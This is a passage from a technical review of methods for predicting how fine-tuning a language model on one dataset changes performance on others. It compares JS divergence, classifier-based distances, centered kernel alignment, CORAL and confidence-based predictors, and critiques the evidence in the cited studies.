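For Qwen, the correlation with the second version was also 0.77 after training on code and 0.71 after training on health conversations. Plain similarity between activations on the training and evaluation domains had a correlation of only 0.11 after training on LIMO. That is a poor result for the idea that closer sets change more, although it comes from one model and one training set.

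The evaluation probably makes the score look better than it is, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues chose the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, and leaving out the middle raises correlations. If the changes were normally distributed, keeping four subjects from each end of the 14 would turn a correlation of 0.5 into about 0.6. With only eight subjects, a correlation of 0.79 also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 0.2 to 0.96.

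The score predicts how much accuracy will change but not whether it will rise or fall. This mattered little here because training on LIMO lowered accuracy in nearly every subject. In the Qwen model, accuracy fell by 9.8 points in engineering and 0.2 in law. The score would be harder to use for a training set that improves some subjects and damages others. The experiments also don't test whether it predicts harmful answers.

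It did help choose more training data. The researchers added 220 engineering and law examples to LIMO in proportion to the two scores, using the untrained model's answers. Performance on the two subjects was then balanced, and accuracy on a separate math test rose from 74.7% to 80.1%, compared with 81.3% after training on LIMO alone.

The method failed when the team trained Qwen by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of showing it answers to imitate. The score correlated only weakly with the changes in accuracy, and the estimated features matched the actual ones much less often. When the researchers substituted the features that training had changed most, the correlation became strong again. The problem was therefore in the first step, estimating the features, but this substitution can't be used in a forecast because it requires the trained model. Worked solutions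 may be poor predictors of which features reinforcement learning will change because the model never trains on them.

A forecaster could combine the two approaches by computing the JS divergence between A and B on only the 100 selected features. Comparing how well this divergence and the transferability score each correlate with transfer would show whether overlap adds anything once the directions are known.

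### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

A classifier can estimate JS divergence without histograms. The forecaster gives it equally many activations from A and B and trains it to output the probability that each came from A. For an activation $h$, the best possible answer is

$$c^*(h) = \frac{P(h)}{P(h) + Q(h)}$$

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) derived this formula in *Generative Adversarial Nets* for a method that trains one network to generate data and another to distinguish the generated data from real data. They also showed how the best classifier's performance relates to JS divergence.

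The usual measure of performance is cross-entropy, the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct set. For the best classifier, this is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2} \operatorname*{avg}_{h \in A} \log_2 \frac{P(h)}{P(h) + Q(h)} - \tfrac{1}{2} \operatorname*{avg}_{h \in B} \log_2 \frac{Q(h)}{P(h) + Q(h)} = 1 - \text{JS}(P, Q)$$

The two sides are equal because $P + Q = 2M$, which makes each logarithm 1 less than the corresponding one in the definition of JS divergence. If the best classifier has a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits, the JS divergence is 0.6 bits.

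A trained classifier's cross-entropy is, on average, at least as high as the best possible classifier's, so subtracting it from 1 bit gives a lower bound on the divergence, apart from sampling error. An overconfident classifier can have a cross-entropy above 1 bit, which makes the estimate negative. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AUROC, the ranking score used earlier for linear probes.

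The bound holds only for prompts the classifier did not train on. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) shows that a flexible classifier fitted to finite samples ends up outputting one constant value on each set. Its training cross-entropy is then 0, and the estimated divergence is 1 bit for every pair. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) avoids this by shuffling the labeled examples, training on one part and measuring accuracy on the rest. Accuracy near 50% means the classifier has found no difference. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) suggests leaving out one example at a time instead, which wastes less data but takes more computation.

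The proxy A-distance uses the classifier's error rate on new prompts in place of cross-entropy:

$$d_A = 2\,(1 - 2 \times \text{error})$$

The distance is 0 when the classifier guesses at random and 2 when it makes no mistakes. In the two-cluster example, a vertical line separates A from C perfectly, so their distance is 2. No straight line separates A from B, because B lies between A's two activations. The best line misclassifies one of those two activations. With the two sets weighted equally, that is an error of 25%, so the distance is 1. With a linear classifier, B is therefore closer to A than C is, in agreement with the linear learner. A curved boundary would separate both pairs, so both distances would be 2.

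Like JS divergence, the proxy A-distance levels off as two sets move apart. The table gives both for two Gaussian clouds with the same spread:

| Gap in standard deviations | JS divergence | Lowest error | Proxy A-distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.16 bits | 31% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.49 bits | 16% | 1.37 |
| 4 | 0.91 bits | 2.3% | 1.91 |
| 6 | 0.99 bits | 0.13% | 1.99 |

With 200 test prompts, the difference between the last two rows is about five mistakes versus none.

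### When every pair separates

When dimensions outnumber prompts, linear classifiers are affected by the same problem that inflates the Fisher distance. Nearly every pair of sets, even two random halves of one set, can be separated with a training error of 0, which gives a distance of 2. Testing on new prompts raises the error for random halves to about 50%, but it may not help with sets from different sources.

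Small differences add up across many dimensions. Two sets that differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 4,096 independent dimensions are 6.4 standard deviations apart along the best direction, where a classifier would misclassify only 0.07% of prompts. A difference in format is even easier to detect. If the training prompts are all short questions and each evaluation set has its own template, a classifier can tell the sets apart without using anything relevant to how training transfers. All the distances are then close to 2. With 200 test prompts, each additional mistake changes the distance by 0.02, so one or two unusual prompts could decide the ranking.

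Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* when they tried to predict how much a model benefits from seeing specialized data during pretraining instead of only during fine-tuning. They expected larger benefits for data less like ordinary web text. One of their predictors was a logistic regression trained on sentence embeddings to separate the specialized text from web text.

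An experiment on English-to-Japanese translation varied the share of Japanese text in the pretraining data. As expected, the classifier's AUROC correlated with the benefit at +0.90. But across three specialized datasets (chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs), the correlation was −0.98. The classifier separated all three from web text almost perfectly. Its lowest AUROC, 0.988, was for music, which benefited most.

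Baek and colleagues suggest that the embeddings capture surface similarities, such as the ordinary keyboard characters in both web text and music notation. Another likely cause is that the scores could barely vary. Three datasets are also too few to establish a reversed relationship, since with three points a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about 13% of the time.

Reducing the number of dimensions makes the domains harder to separate, but it can remove information that the task needs. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, introduced the proxy A-distance with an experiment on dimension reduction. They trained a part-of-speech tagger on financial news and tested it on biomedical abstracts, using three representations of the text: all three million features, a random projection to 200 dimensions, and a 200-dimensional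 projection based on words that behave similarly in both domains.

| Representation | Proxy A-distance | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Projection based on shared words | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The two projections made the domains almost equally hard to tell apart, but one had more than twice the error of the other. The random projection had also lost much of the information needed to label the financial text. Reducing dimensions until the distances differ therefore does not guarantee a better forecast.

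It is safer to put all the prompts in the same format before collecting activations. The forecaster can also use the classifier's scores for individual prompts instead of its error rate. The formula for the best classifier gives the log-odds that an activation came from A as $\log_2 P(h)/Q(h)$, which has no fixed maximum. Training one classifier to separate A from a broad mix of ordinary prompts would give every evaluation prompt a score on the same scale. It would also avoid the need to train a new classifier for each pair of sets, which Ruder and colleagues counted as a drawback of the A-distance.

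## Centered kernel alignment and why it answers a different question

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs. A forecaster instead has one representation (the untrained model's activations at some layer) and two different sets of inputs. CKA therefore needs adapting before it can compare two prompt sets.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks. It starts with the activations of the same $n$ prompts in both representations, as the rows of two matrices $X$ and $Y$:

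1. Subtract each column's average, which moves both centroids to the origin.
2. For each representation, make a table of the dot products between every pair of prompts.
3. Treat the two tables as long vectors and take the cosine between them.

In symbols, with $X$ and $Y$ already centered,

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top, YY^\top \rangle}{\lVert XX^\top \rVert_F\, \lVert YY^\top \rVert_F} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

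The result ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose four prompts have these activations at two layers of a model:

| Prompt | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, formal | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Medical, casual | (3, −1) | (1, −3) |
| Financial, formal | (−3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Financial, casual | (−3, −1) | (−1, −3) |

Layer 10 mainly separates the topics and layer 20 mainly separates the tones. The dot products of the formal medical prompt with the four prompts are 10, 8, −8 and −10 at layer 10, and 10, −8, 8 and −10 at layer 20. The other rows of the tables follow the same pattern, so the CKA is (100 − 64 − 64 + 100) / (100 + 64 + 64 + 100), or 0.22.

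CKA depends on the order of the prompts. Comparing layer 10 with a copy of itself in which the two middle prompts are swapped also gives 0.22 instead of 1. Two unrelated prompt sets have no correct order, and the formula doesn't work if they differ in size.

Rotating all the activations in one representation, or multiplying them by a constant, doesn't change CKA. This suits comparisons between separately trained networks, whose coordinates have no common meaning. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture from different random starting weights and tried to match each layer to its counterpart in the other networks. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, and linear regression 45.4%. Within one model, however, the same later weights process every prompt's activation, so its direction and length affect the model's output.

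Centering causes a bigger problem for forecasting because it removes the shift between centroids that centroid distance measures. Adding the same vector to every activation gives a CKA of exactly 1 between the original and shifted activations, however long the vector is.

### The same questions under different instructions

One way to get matching rows is to ask the same questions in two formats or under two system prompts. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares fast and slow thinking modes this way, computing CKA only on the question tokens because the instructions differ.

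Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, applied the idea to 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 100 questions under each of 20 system prompts and with none. Each row of their matrices is a token, and they averaged the CKA over questions. They counted a layer as changed if its average CKA with the no-prompt version fell below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, these were the average shares of layers that changed:

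| Type of system prompt | Layers changed |
|---|---|
| Persona, such as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Output format | 44.5% |
| Subject area | 26.2% |
| Safety rules | 7.3% |
| Minimal instruction | 4.9% |

CKA found layers that matter for behavior. On ten coding questions, Usama and Chang replaced the activations at the five layers that changed most by CKA with those from the run without a system prompt. In the three largest models, this changed their measure of code in the output by more than 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale, while replacing activations at the five least-changed layers changed it by less than 0.03. The most-changed layers also had the larger effect in 13 of the 14 smaller models.

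Usama and Chang conclude that models detect safety instructions without deeply acting on them. Another explanation is that a safety instruction may add much the same vector to every activation. CKA centers activations before comparing them, so it would miss such a shift even if it had a large effect on behavior. We would also expect such a shift to let a classifier tell the type of system prompt from the difference between activations with and without it, which one did with an average accuracy of 97.8%. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's experiments make this explanation plausible, since a shift common to all inputs explained the largest share of the change when they varied the instruction.

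The same caution applies to the comparison of safety rules with the instruction "You have no restrictions." Across layers, the two CKA profiles had an average correlation of 0.997, so both instructions rearrange the activations most at the same layers, but they could still push the activations in opposite directions.

A forecaster could use paired prompts to find which system prompts make a model reorganize its representations of the training questions. But CKA would discard the training centroid, which Kwon and colleagues used to find system prompts that bring back a trained behavior.

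### Comparing two sets without pairs

Covariance matrices offer a way around the pairing, because prompt sets of any size produce matrices of the same shape. Their cosine is

$$\cos(C_A, C_B) = \frac{\langle C_A, C_B \rangle}{\lVert C_A \rVert_F\, \lVert C_B \rVert_F}$$

This compares relationships between coordinates instead of relationships between prompts. It requires both sets of activations to come from the same layer of the same model. It changes if one set is rotated, which CKA does not, but it still ignores the centroids.

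In the two-cluster example, A and C have the same covariance matrix, so their cosine is 1. B has a single prompt and therefore no spread, so its cosine with A is 0/0, which is undefined wherever that prompt lies. Adding a second prompt fixes this. If B's activations were (4, 0.01) and (4, −0.01), the cosine would be 1, and if they were (4.01, 0) and (3.99, 0), it would be 0. Tiny variations can therefore decide the result for a narrow evaluation set. CORAL avoids this because it subtracts the matrices, which takes the amount of spread into account.

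Vance and Flynn (2024), in *Measuring Domain Shifts using Deep Learning Remote Photoplethysmography Model Similarity*, tested what happens when researchers ignore the pairing requirement. They used networks that estimate heart rate from videos of faces, trained on each of 21 datasets in turn and tested on the others. They tried three measures:

| Comparison | Correlation with error |
|---|---|
| One model, different videos as the matching rows | −0.125 |
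| One model, each dataset's map of CKA between layers | 0.781 |
| Two trained models, same videos | −0.896 |

Ordinary CKA (top row) was nearly useless because it compared unrelated videos. For example, their pulses were at different phases.

The layer map solves this by pairing each video with itself. For each dataset, Vance and Flynn computed the CKA between every pair of layers, then averaged the absolute differences between the training and test datasets' maps. A large average difference means the network transforms the two datasets differently from layer to layer, and it was associated with larger errors. The method needs no labels from the test dataset. A forecaster could compute the same maps from an untrained language model's activations on A and B, though that would be a new use of the method.

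The outcome here was the error on each dataset, not a change caused by training. Some datasets were hard for nearly every model. One of these, in which a pulsating light shone on people's faces, also had layer maps that stood out. Part of the 0.781 may therefore reflect which datasets are unusual or difficult in general. For the model trained on the pulsating-light videos, the correlation was −0.04.

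### Before and after training

CKA is most naturally used to compare two versions of one model. After training a model on A, a researcher can run B's prompts through the original and trained versions, compute the CKA between the two sets of activations, and then do the same for C. If the value is lower for C than for B, training rearranged C's activations more. This describes transfer after training but can't predict it, because it requires the trained model. CKA also doesn't detect any shift common to all prompts, such as the one Minder and colleagues found after narrow fine-tuning.

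The values for B and C are also hard to compare because CKA depends partly on the prompt set. Similar inputs tend to produce similar activations in any network. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, give an extreme case with 20 images. At the first layer, two networks with heavily randomized weights had a CKA of 0.99, while a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version had 0.95. Their correction uses regression to remove the part of each similarity table explained by similarity between the raw inputs, which changed the values to 0.43 and 0.72.

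The correction also reversed a result for language. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned copies of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, to rate how similar two sentences are in English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. They expected the original and fine-tuned models to stay more alike for languages closer to English, which made up the largest share of the pretraining data. They measured closeness by how hard it was for a classifier to tell the languages apart. The rank correlation between closeness and CKA was −0.23 before the correction and 0.72 after. For four styles of image, the correlation rose from 0.68 to 0.75. These correlations are based on only four languages and four styles, although the team repeated the training ten times.

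### Small samples, noise and outliers

With only two prompts, CKA is 1 for any two representations, as long as each gives the two prompts different activations. After centering, one prompt's activation is always the negative of the other's, so the similarity tables for both representations have the same pattern.

The same bias affects larger samples. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for two unrelated random matrices. If both have $n$ rows and $d$ columns, it reduces to

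$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{d + n + 1}$$

This assumes equal spread in every dimension. For activations concentrated in fewer directions, the effective number of dimensions takes the place of $d$:

| Prompts | 4,096 effective dimensions | 100 effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

Murphy and colleagues showed the effect by comparing the activations of image classifiers with recordings of brain activity from people looking at pictures. When they shuffled the recordings so that these no longer matched the pictures, CKA stayed the same for magnetic recordings (MEG) and fell only slightly for brain scans (fMRI).

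As with the biased estimate of MMD, the cause is the self-pairs on the diagonals of the similarity tables. A debiased version of CKA leaves them out and adjusts the centering. It averages about zero for unrelated data and can be negative. In the brain experiment, it gave zero for the shuffled recordings, a small positive value for the correctly matched scans, and nothing for the magnetic recordings. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) uses an estimator of this kind on small batches of inputs, which avoids keeping all the activations in memory.

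Usama and Chang applied the standard formula to the tokens of single questions, which are very small samples. For a 20-token question, unrelated activations with 4,096 equally important dimensions would have a CKA of 0.995, well above their threshold of 0.95. With 100 effective dimensions, it would be 0.83. Their counts of changed layers are therefore probably too low, although this alone doesn't explain why personas changed more layers than safety rules did.

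Even without unrelated data, CKA can need many inputs to give a stable value. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models was stable with 10,000 images. A version with a narrow Gaussian kernel, which depends more on fine detail, needed 30,000.

Noise can also lower CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two identical representations and adds strong, irrelevant noise to one of them. If the original has $k$ dimensions and there are $n$ rows, CKA falls to at most about $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 rows, that is 0.1, even though the noisy representation still contains all the original information.

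A single unusual prompt can do similar damage, because CKA gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proves a formula for the CKA between two copies of a representation when some of the activations in one copy move far away. If the representation has 100 effective dimensions and only one of 10,000 prompts moves, starting from an activation of typical length, CKA falls to about 0.001.

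They also tested this on an image classifier's activations for 10,000 images. Moving one image's activation far enough greatly reduced CKA. Moving the activations of a whole class, in a direction that kept them on the same side of every class boundary, brought CKA close to zero, although the same linear classifier still labeled both versions with over 90% accuracy. In language models, a few prompts with very long activation vectors could dominate CKA in the same way, so recomputing it without them is a useful check.

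### Similar answers from dissimilar representations

CKA is useful for studying transfer only if it tracks changes in behavior, and Davari and colleagues found that it often doesn't have to. They retrained an image classifier to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. The classifier's accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they raised the CKA between all layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it. They could also make the map of CKA values look like a Christmas tree or a sword while keeping accuracy above 85%.

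CKA can also be insensitive to changes that matter. According to Davari and colleagues, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt showed in 2021 that removing low-variance components from a representation hardly changes CKA, even when it makes linear probes much less accurate. This matters for harmful behavior, which may depend on a direction with little variance.

Ding and colleagues also proposed testing whether networks with similar representations are similarly accurate on unfamiliar data. Cui and colleagues repeated this test with 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. They compared the others with the classifier that did best on corrupted images. The rank correlation between CKA dissimilarity on ordinary images and the difference in accuracy on corrupted images was 0.14. Removing the influence of input similarity raised the correlation only to 0.15.

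How well a representation measure tracks differences in predictions also depends on the learner. In *GULP*, Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) fitted ridge regressions from the activations of 37 image networks to random labels and measured how much the predictions differed. At each ridge penalty, their own distance, GULP, tracked these differences best when set to the same penalty. GULP rescales activations by a stabilized inverse covariance, like the covariance-corrected cosine, and becomes closely related to CKA when the penalty is large. CKA therefore suits a learner that relies on high-variance directions better than one that can use low-variance ones.

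In the layer example, layers 10 and 20 contain the same information about topic and tone, and a linear readout could recover either one from either layer. Their CKA is only 0.22 because they weight topic and tone differently. If the larger coordinates were 10 instead of 3, the CKA would be 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that linear CKA can tend to zero between representations that support exactly the same function. Duplicating features is enough to cause this.

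Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can assign almost the same probabilities to every output and still have representations that no linear map makes equal. The result holds for a class of models that includes language models.

The construction has four possible outputs and two dimensions. In one model, the output vectors point north, east, south and west, and each input's activation points toward the correct output. A second model swaps east and south. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other, because a map that keeps north in place must also keep south in place. But as the output vectors get longer, both models give nearly all the probability to the correct output, so their predictions converge. With one input per output, the CKA between their activations stays at 0.5.

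Fine-tuned versions of one model start from the same weights, so they are probably less likely to differ in this way than models trained separately. Even so, CKA on an evaluation set can be low when the model's answers haven't changed, and it can stay high after a harmful shift.

### Choosing which task to train on first

Researchers have also used the similarity of networks' representations to predict transfer between tasks. Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, is closely related to CKA. It typically makes a table of distances between inputs for each of two networks and then correlates the tables. In 2019, Dwivedi and Roig applied it to networks trained for different vision tasks. They gave the networks the same images and used the similarity of their representations to choose one to fine-tune for a new task. Duality diagram similarity, a method from 2020,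 extends this approach to a broader family of measures.

These comparisons need a trained network for each task and the same images for both networks. They show whether two tasks need similar features, and the outcome measured is how well a network learns the new task with further training. In training transfer, by contrast, the model never trains on the evaluation set.

Language researchers face a similar choice when they train a model on an intermediate task before a target task with little data. In *Exploring the Effectiveness and Consistency of Task Selection in Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested all 130 combinations of 13 intermediate and 10 target tasks, including question answering and sentiment analysis. They kept the weights of T5, a language model, fixed and trained only a soft prompt, a sequence of 100 vectors placed before the text. They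 compared ways of ranking the intermediate tasks by how much they would help each target. None of these methods used CKA, but several are relevant to the choice between comparing averages and making fuller comparisons.

| Method | Ranking score (100 is perfect) | Average target-task score |
|---|---|---|
| No intermediate task | – | 77.20 |
| Random choice | 77.89 | 77.58 |
| Largest dataset | 78.00 | 77.72 |
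| Cosine between average sentence embeddings | 79.26 | 77.92 |
| Cosine between average soft-prompt vectors | 81.85 | 78.11 |
| Best match for each soft-prompt vector | 82.5 | – |

The sentence-embedding method compares the centroids of the two datasets, using a separate encoder instead of the model's own activations. It ranked tasks only slightly better than chance. The soft-prompt methods did better, but they require training on both tasks first, so they don't forecast transfer from the untrained model.

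The last method keeps the 100 vectors separate instead of averaging them. For each position, it finds the highest similarity to any vector in the other soft prompt, then averages these values. It beat the plain average by less than one point. Choosing an intermediate task by average soft-prompt vectors improved the target-task score by only 0.91 points over using no intermediate task, compared with 0.38 for a random choice. Results varied widely between training runs for the targets with the least data.

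## Studies that compare the measures directly

Two studies compared centroid and distributional measures on text classifiers. In one, cosine distance between centroids predicted accuracy on new data better than any other measure tested. In the other, cosine distance was nearly useless on two of the three tasks.

### Sixteen kinds of review

Guo and colleagues compared five distances before they used any of them as a training loss. They encoded 200 reviews from each of 16 product and film categories as 128-dimensional vectors, using an off-the-shelf sentence encoder. They then trained a sentiment classifier on each category, tested it on the others, and correlated its accuracy with the distance between the training and test categories. The classifier was a separate network, so the distances do not come from its activations.

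As a second test, they counted the categories that were closer to a fresh sample of their own reviews than to any other category.

| Distance | Correlation with accuracy | Categories closest to themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between centroids | 0.79 | 15 of 16 |
| Euclidean between centroids | 0.67 | 16 of 16 |
| Fisher | 0.65 | 14 of 16 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.59 | 15 of 16 |
| CORAL | 0.39 | 12 of 16 |

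The correlations appear as positive numbers, so a higher value means better prediction. Euclidean distance separated the categories perfectly but predicted accuracy less well than cosine. When Guo and colleagues later combined several distances, they left out cosine because it added almost nothing to the separation, even though it was the best predictor of accuracy.

CORAL's poor result may be partly sampling noise. If the vectors spread equally in all 128 dimensions, two samples of 200 reviews from the same category would have an expected CORAL distance of about 1.3 times the squared size of the covariance matrix.

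Cosine's lead is also less certain because the 240 ordered pairs come from only 16 categories. Each category appears in 30 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent. With only 16 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval for cosine's correlation of 0.79 would run from about 0.48 to 0.92, which includes the values for every other measure except CORAL. The comparison between the five distances is somewhat more precise than this, because they all use the same pairs. Still, the safest reading is that MMD gained nothing over centroids here, not that centroids are reliably better.

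### Twelve measures on three tasks

Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Divergences*, tested 12 measures on 130 combinations of training and test domain. The tasks were tagging parts of speech, finding names of people, places and organizations, and classifying sentiment. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on one domain and measured how much its performance dropped on another. They computed most of the measures from DistilBERT's last-layer activations, averaged over the tokens of each text, and others from word counts alone.

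The table gives the correlations between the main measures and the drop in performance.

| Measure | Computed from | Parts of speech | Names | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Activations | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| CORAL | Activations | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Wasserstein | Activations | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| MMD, energy kernel | Activations | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | Activations | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
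| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | Activations | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Proxy A-distance | Trained classifier | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| JS divergence | Word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Vocabulary overlap, sign reversed | Word lists | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.57 |

No measure was best on all three tasks. Vocabulary overlap, the share of the test domain's words that also occur in the training domain, did about as well as Wasserstein distance or MMD. Before relying on activations, it is therefore worth checking that they predict transfer better than vocabulary overlap does.

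Most differences between the distributional measures are too small to interpret. The sentiment task had five domains, which give only 20 ordered pairs. Even if those pairs were independent, the 95% interval for JS divergence's correlation of 0.71 would run from 0.39 to 0.88.

The test of the Gaussian kernel was probably unfair, because Kashyap and colleagues used a software package's default width of 0.05. At that width, two activations only 0.2 apart have a similarity of 0.0003. DistilBERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so two that close would differ by about 0.007 in a typical coordinate. Nearly all pairs of sentences therefore probably had a similarity close to zero. The energy kernel has no width to set, so its results are a better guide to how well MMD can perform on these data.

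Kashyap and colleagues also used silhouette scores to check whether their datasets were separate domains. The score compares each text's average distance to its own dataset with its distance to the nearest other dataset. It is near 1 for well-separated datasets and negative if many texts are closer to another dataset. The scores ranged from −0.28 to 0.02, so the datasets overlapped heavily. A distance between two such datasets averages over texts that may belong to several domains. Kashyap and colleagues recommend defining domains by clustering the activations instead, and a forecaster could group evaluation prompts the same way.

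### Why the two studies disagree about cosine

On sentiment, the two studies found fairly similar correlations for every measure they share except cosine. MMD had a correlation of 0.59 in the first study and 0.52 to 0.62 in the second, and CORAL had 0.39 and 0.27. Cosine had 0.79 in the first and −0.01 in the second. A difference in the data or the outcome would probably have affected the other measures too, so the most likely explanation is that the two teams calculated cosine differently.

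Guo and colleagues took the cosine between two centroids. Kashyap and colleagues call their version "instance based" and cite *Data Selection Strategies for Multi-Domain Sentiment Analysis* (2017), another paper by Ruder, Ghaffari and Breslin. It distinguishes between comparing whole domains and comparing each training example with the target domain. Averaging the scores of individual examples gives

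$$\operatorname*{avg}_{i \in A} \cos(h_i, \mu_B) = \lVert \bar u_A \rVert \cos(\bar u_A, \mu_B)$$

where $\bar u_A$ is the average of A's activations after scaling each to length 1. The cosine on the right is usually close to the cosine between the two centroids. The factor in front of it measures how closely A's examples agree in direction, which has nothing to do with B.

Suppose two training domains have cosines of 0.90 and 0.99 with the test domain. Their factors are 0.90 and 0.70, because the closer domain has more varied texts. Multiplying gives average scores of 0.81 and 0.69, so the closer domain looks farther away. The factor makes no difference when one training set is compared with several evaluation sets, but it can distort a correlation across many training sets. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the appendix to *Domain Divergences* gives only the formula for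 the cosine between two vectors. A large component shared by all DistilBERT activations could also have made the cosines too similar to be informative.

The studies also predict different outcomes, and this matters for forecasting even if it does not explain the conflict. Guo and colleagues' results for three categories show how far accuracy and the drop in accuracy can diverge:

| Training reviews | Test reviews | Accuracy on test reviews | Accuracy on own category | Drop |
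|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Clothing | 67.3% | 73.8% | 6.5 |
| Clothing | Films | 65.8% | 87.2% | 21.4 |
| Films | Baby products | 66.5% | 73.8% | 7.3 |
| Baby products | Films | 64.6% | 85.2% | 20.6 |
| Clothing | Baby products | 78.2% | 87.2% | 9.0 |
| Baby products | Clothing | 78.1% | 85.2% | 7.1 |

Accuracy is nearly the same in both directions, but the drop is about three times as large when the test reviews are about films. Film reviews are hard to classify even for a model trained on them, so that model has less accuracy to lose when tested on other reviews. In these six cases, the best possible symmetric measure would correlate at 0.99 with accuracy but only 0.43 with the drop. The limit for the drop must be higher in Kashyap and colleagues' data, because JS divergence is symmetric and reached 0.71.

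Training transfer is the change in score on the same evaluation set from before training to after, so it is closer to accuracy than to the drop. An untrained sentiment classifier would score about 50% on every category with equally many positive and negative reviews, so its accuracy after training is the transfer plus a constant of about 50 points. Kashyap and colleagues' study is closer to the forecasting task in another respect, because its activations come from the model they later fine-tuned.

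### Confidence as a rival to distance

A classifier's own output can predict its accuracy on new data better than the distance between activations. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, showed this with 12 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. For each distance, they followed the same procedure:

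1. Measure the distance between a classifier's activations on ImageNet and on artificially corrupted versions of it, for example with added blur.
2. Fit a straight line that predicts the loss of accuracy from the distance.
3. Use the line to predict accuracy on a new set of images without labels.

They compared this with a method based on confidence, the highest probability the classifier gives to any label. If average confidence is 80% on ImageNet and 65% on new images, the difference of confidences is 15 points. The simplest forecast is that accuracy falls by the same amount, say from 76% to 61%. Fitting a line to the differences, as they did with the distances, improves the forecast.

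The new sets included either unfamiliar kinds of corruption or natural changes such as video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. The table gives the average error of the predicted accuracy in percentage points.

| Predictor | Natural changes | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no loss of accuracy | 23 | 33 |
| Average confidence | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| MMD | 10 | Below 7.6 |
| Fréchet distance | Above 9.2 | 3.9 |
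| Difference of confidences, fitted line | 5.0 | 3.9 |

The Fréchet distance is the Gaussian formula for Wasserstein distance. It tied for best on new corruptions but did worse than plain average confidence on natural changes. On natural changes, the proxy A-distance was hardly better than assuming no loss. Guillory and colleagues suggest that the distances may mainly capture corruptions, or that a line fitted to corruptions may not suit natural changes. Fitting a relationship between distance and harm on one family of prompts and applying it to another carries the same risk.

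Even the difference of confidences was off by an average of 39 points when predicting accuracy on a set of photographs that other researchers had collected because a classifier got them wrong. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (2023) adds a measure of how evenly a classifier's predictions spread across the labels. This measure had a rank correlation above 0.95 with accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images, but the Fréchet distance also did well on corrupted images.

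These results concern a fixed model on new data, whereas training transfer involves a change in the model. They also don't include plain centroid distance, so they don't show whether whole distributions predict better than averages. The probability a language model gives to a behavior before training is probably the nearest equivalent of confidence, and it is worth comparing with any distance measure.

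### Feature overlap and task complexity

Gao (2026), in *Unified Structural Factors for Transfer Learning Generalization with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*, argues that two other quantities predict transfer much better than distances between distributions. The feature overlap rate resembles subspace overlap, but it uses squared lengths and does not subtract the training centroid:

$$\text{overlap rate} = \operatorname*{avg}_{h' \in B} \frac{\lVert P_A h' \rVert^2}{\lVert h' \rVert^2}$$

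Here $P_A$ projects onto the principal components that account for 95% of A's variance. If that subspace is the horizontal axis, an activation at (3, 4) has an overlap rate of 9/25, or 0.36.

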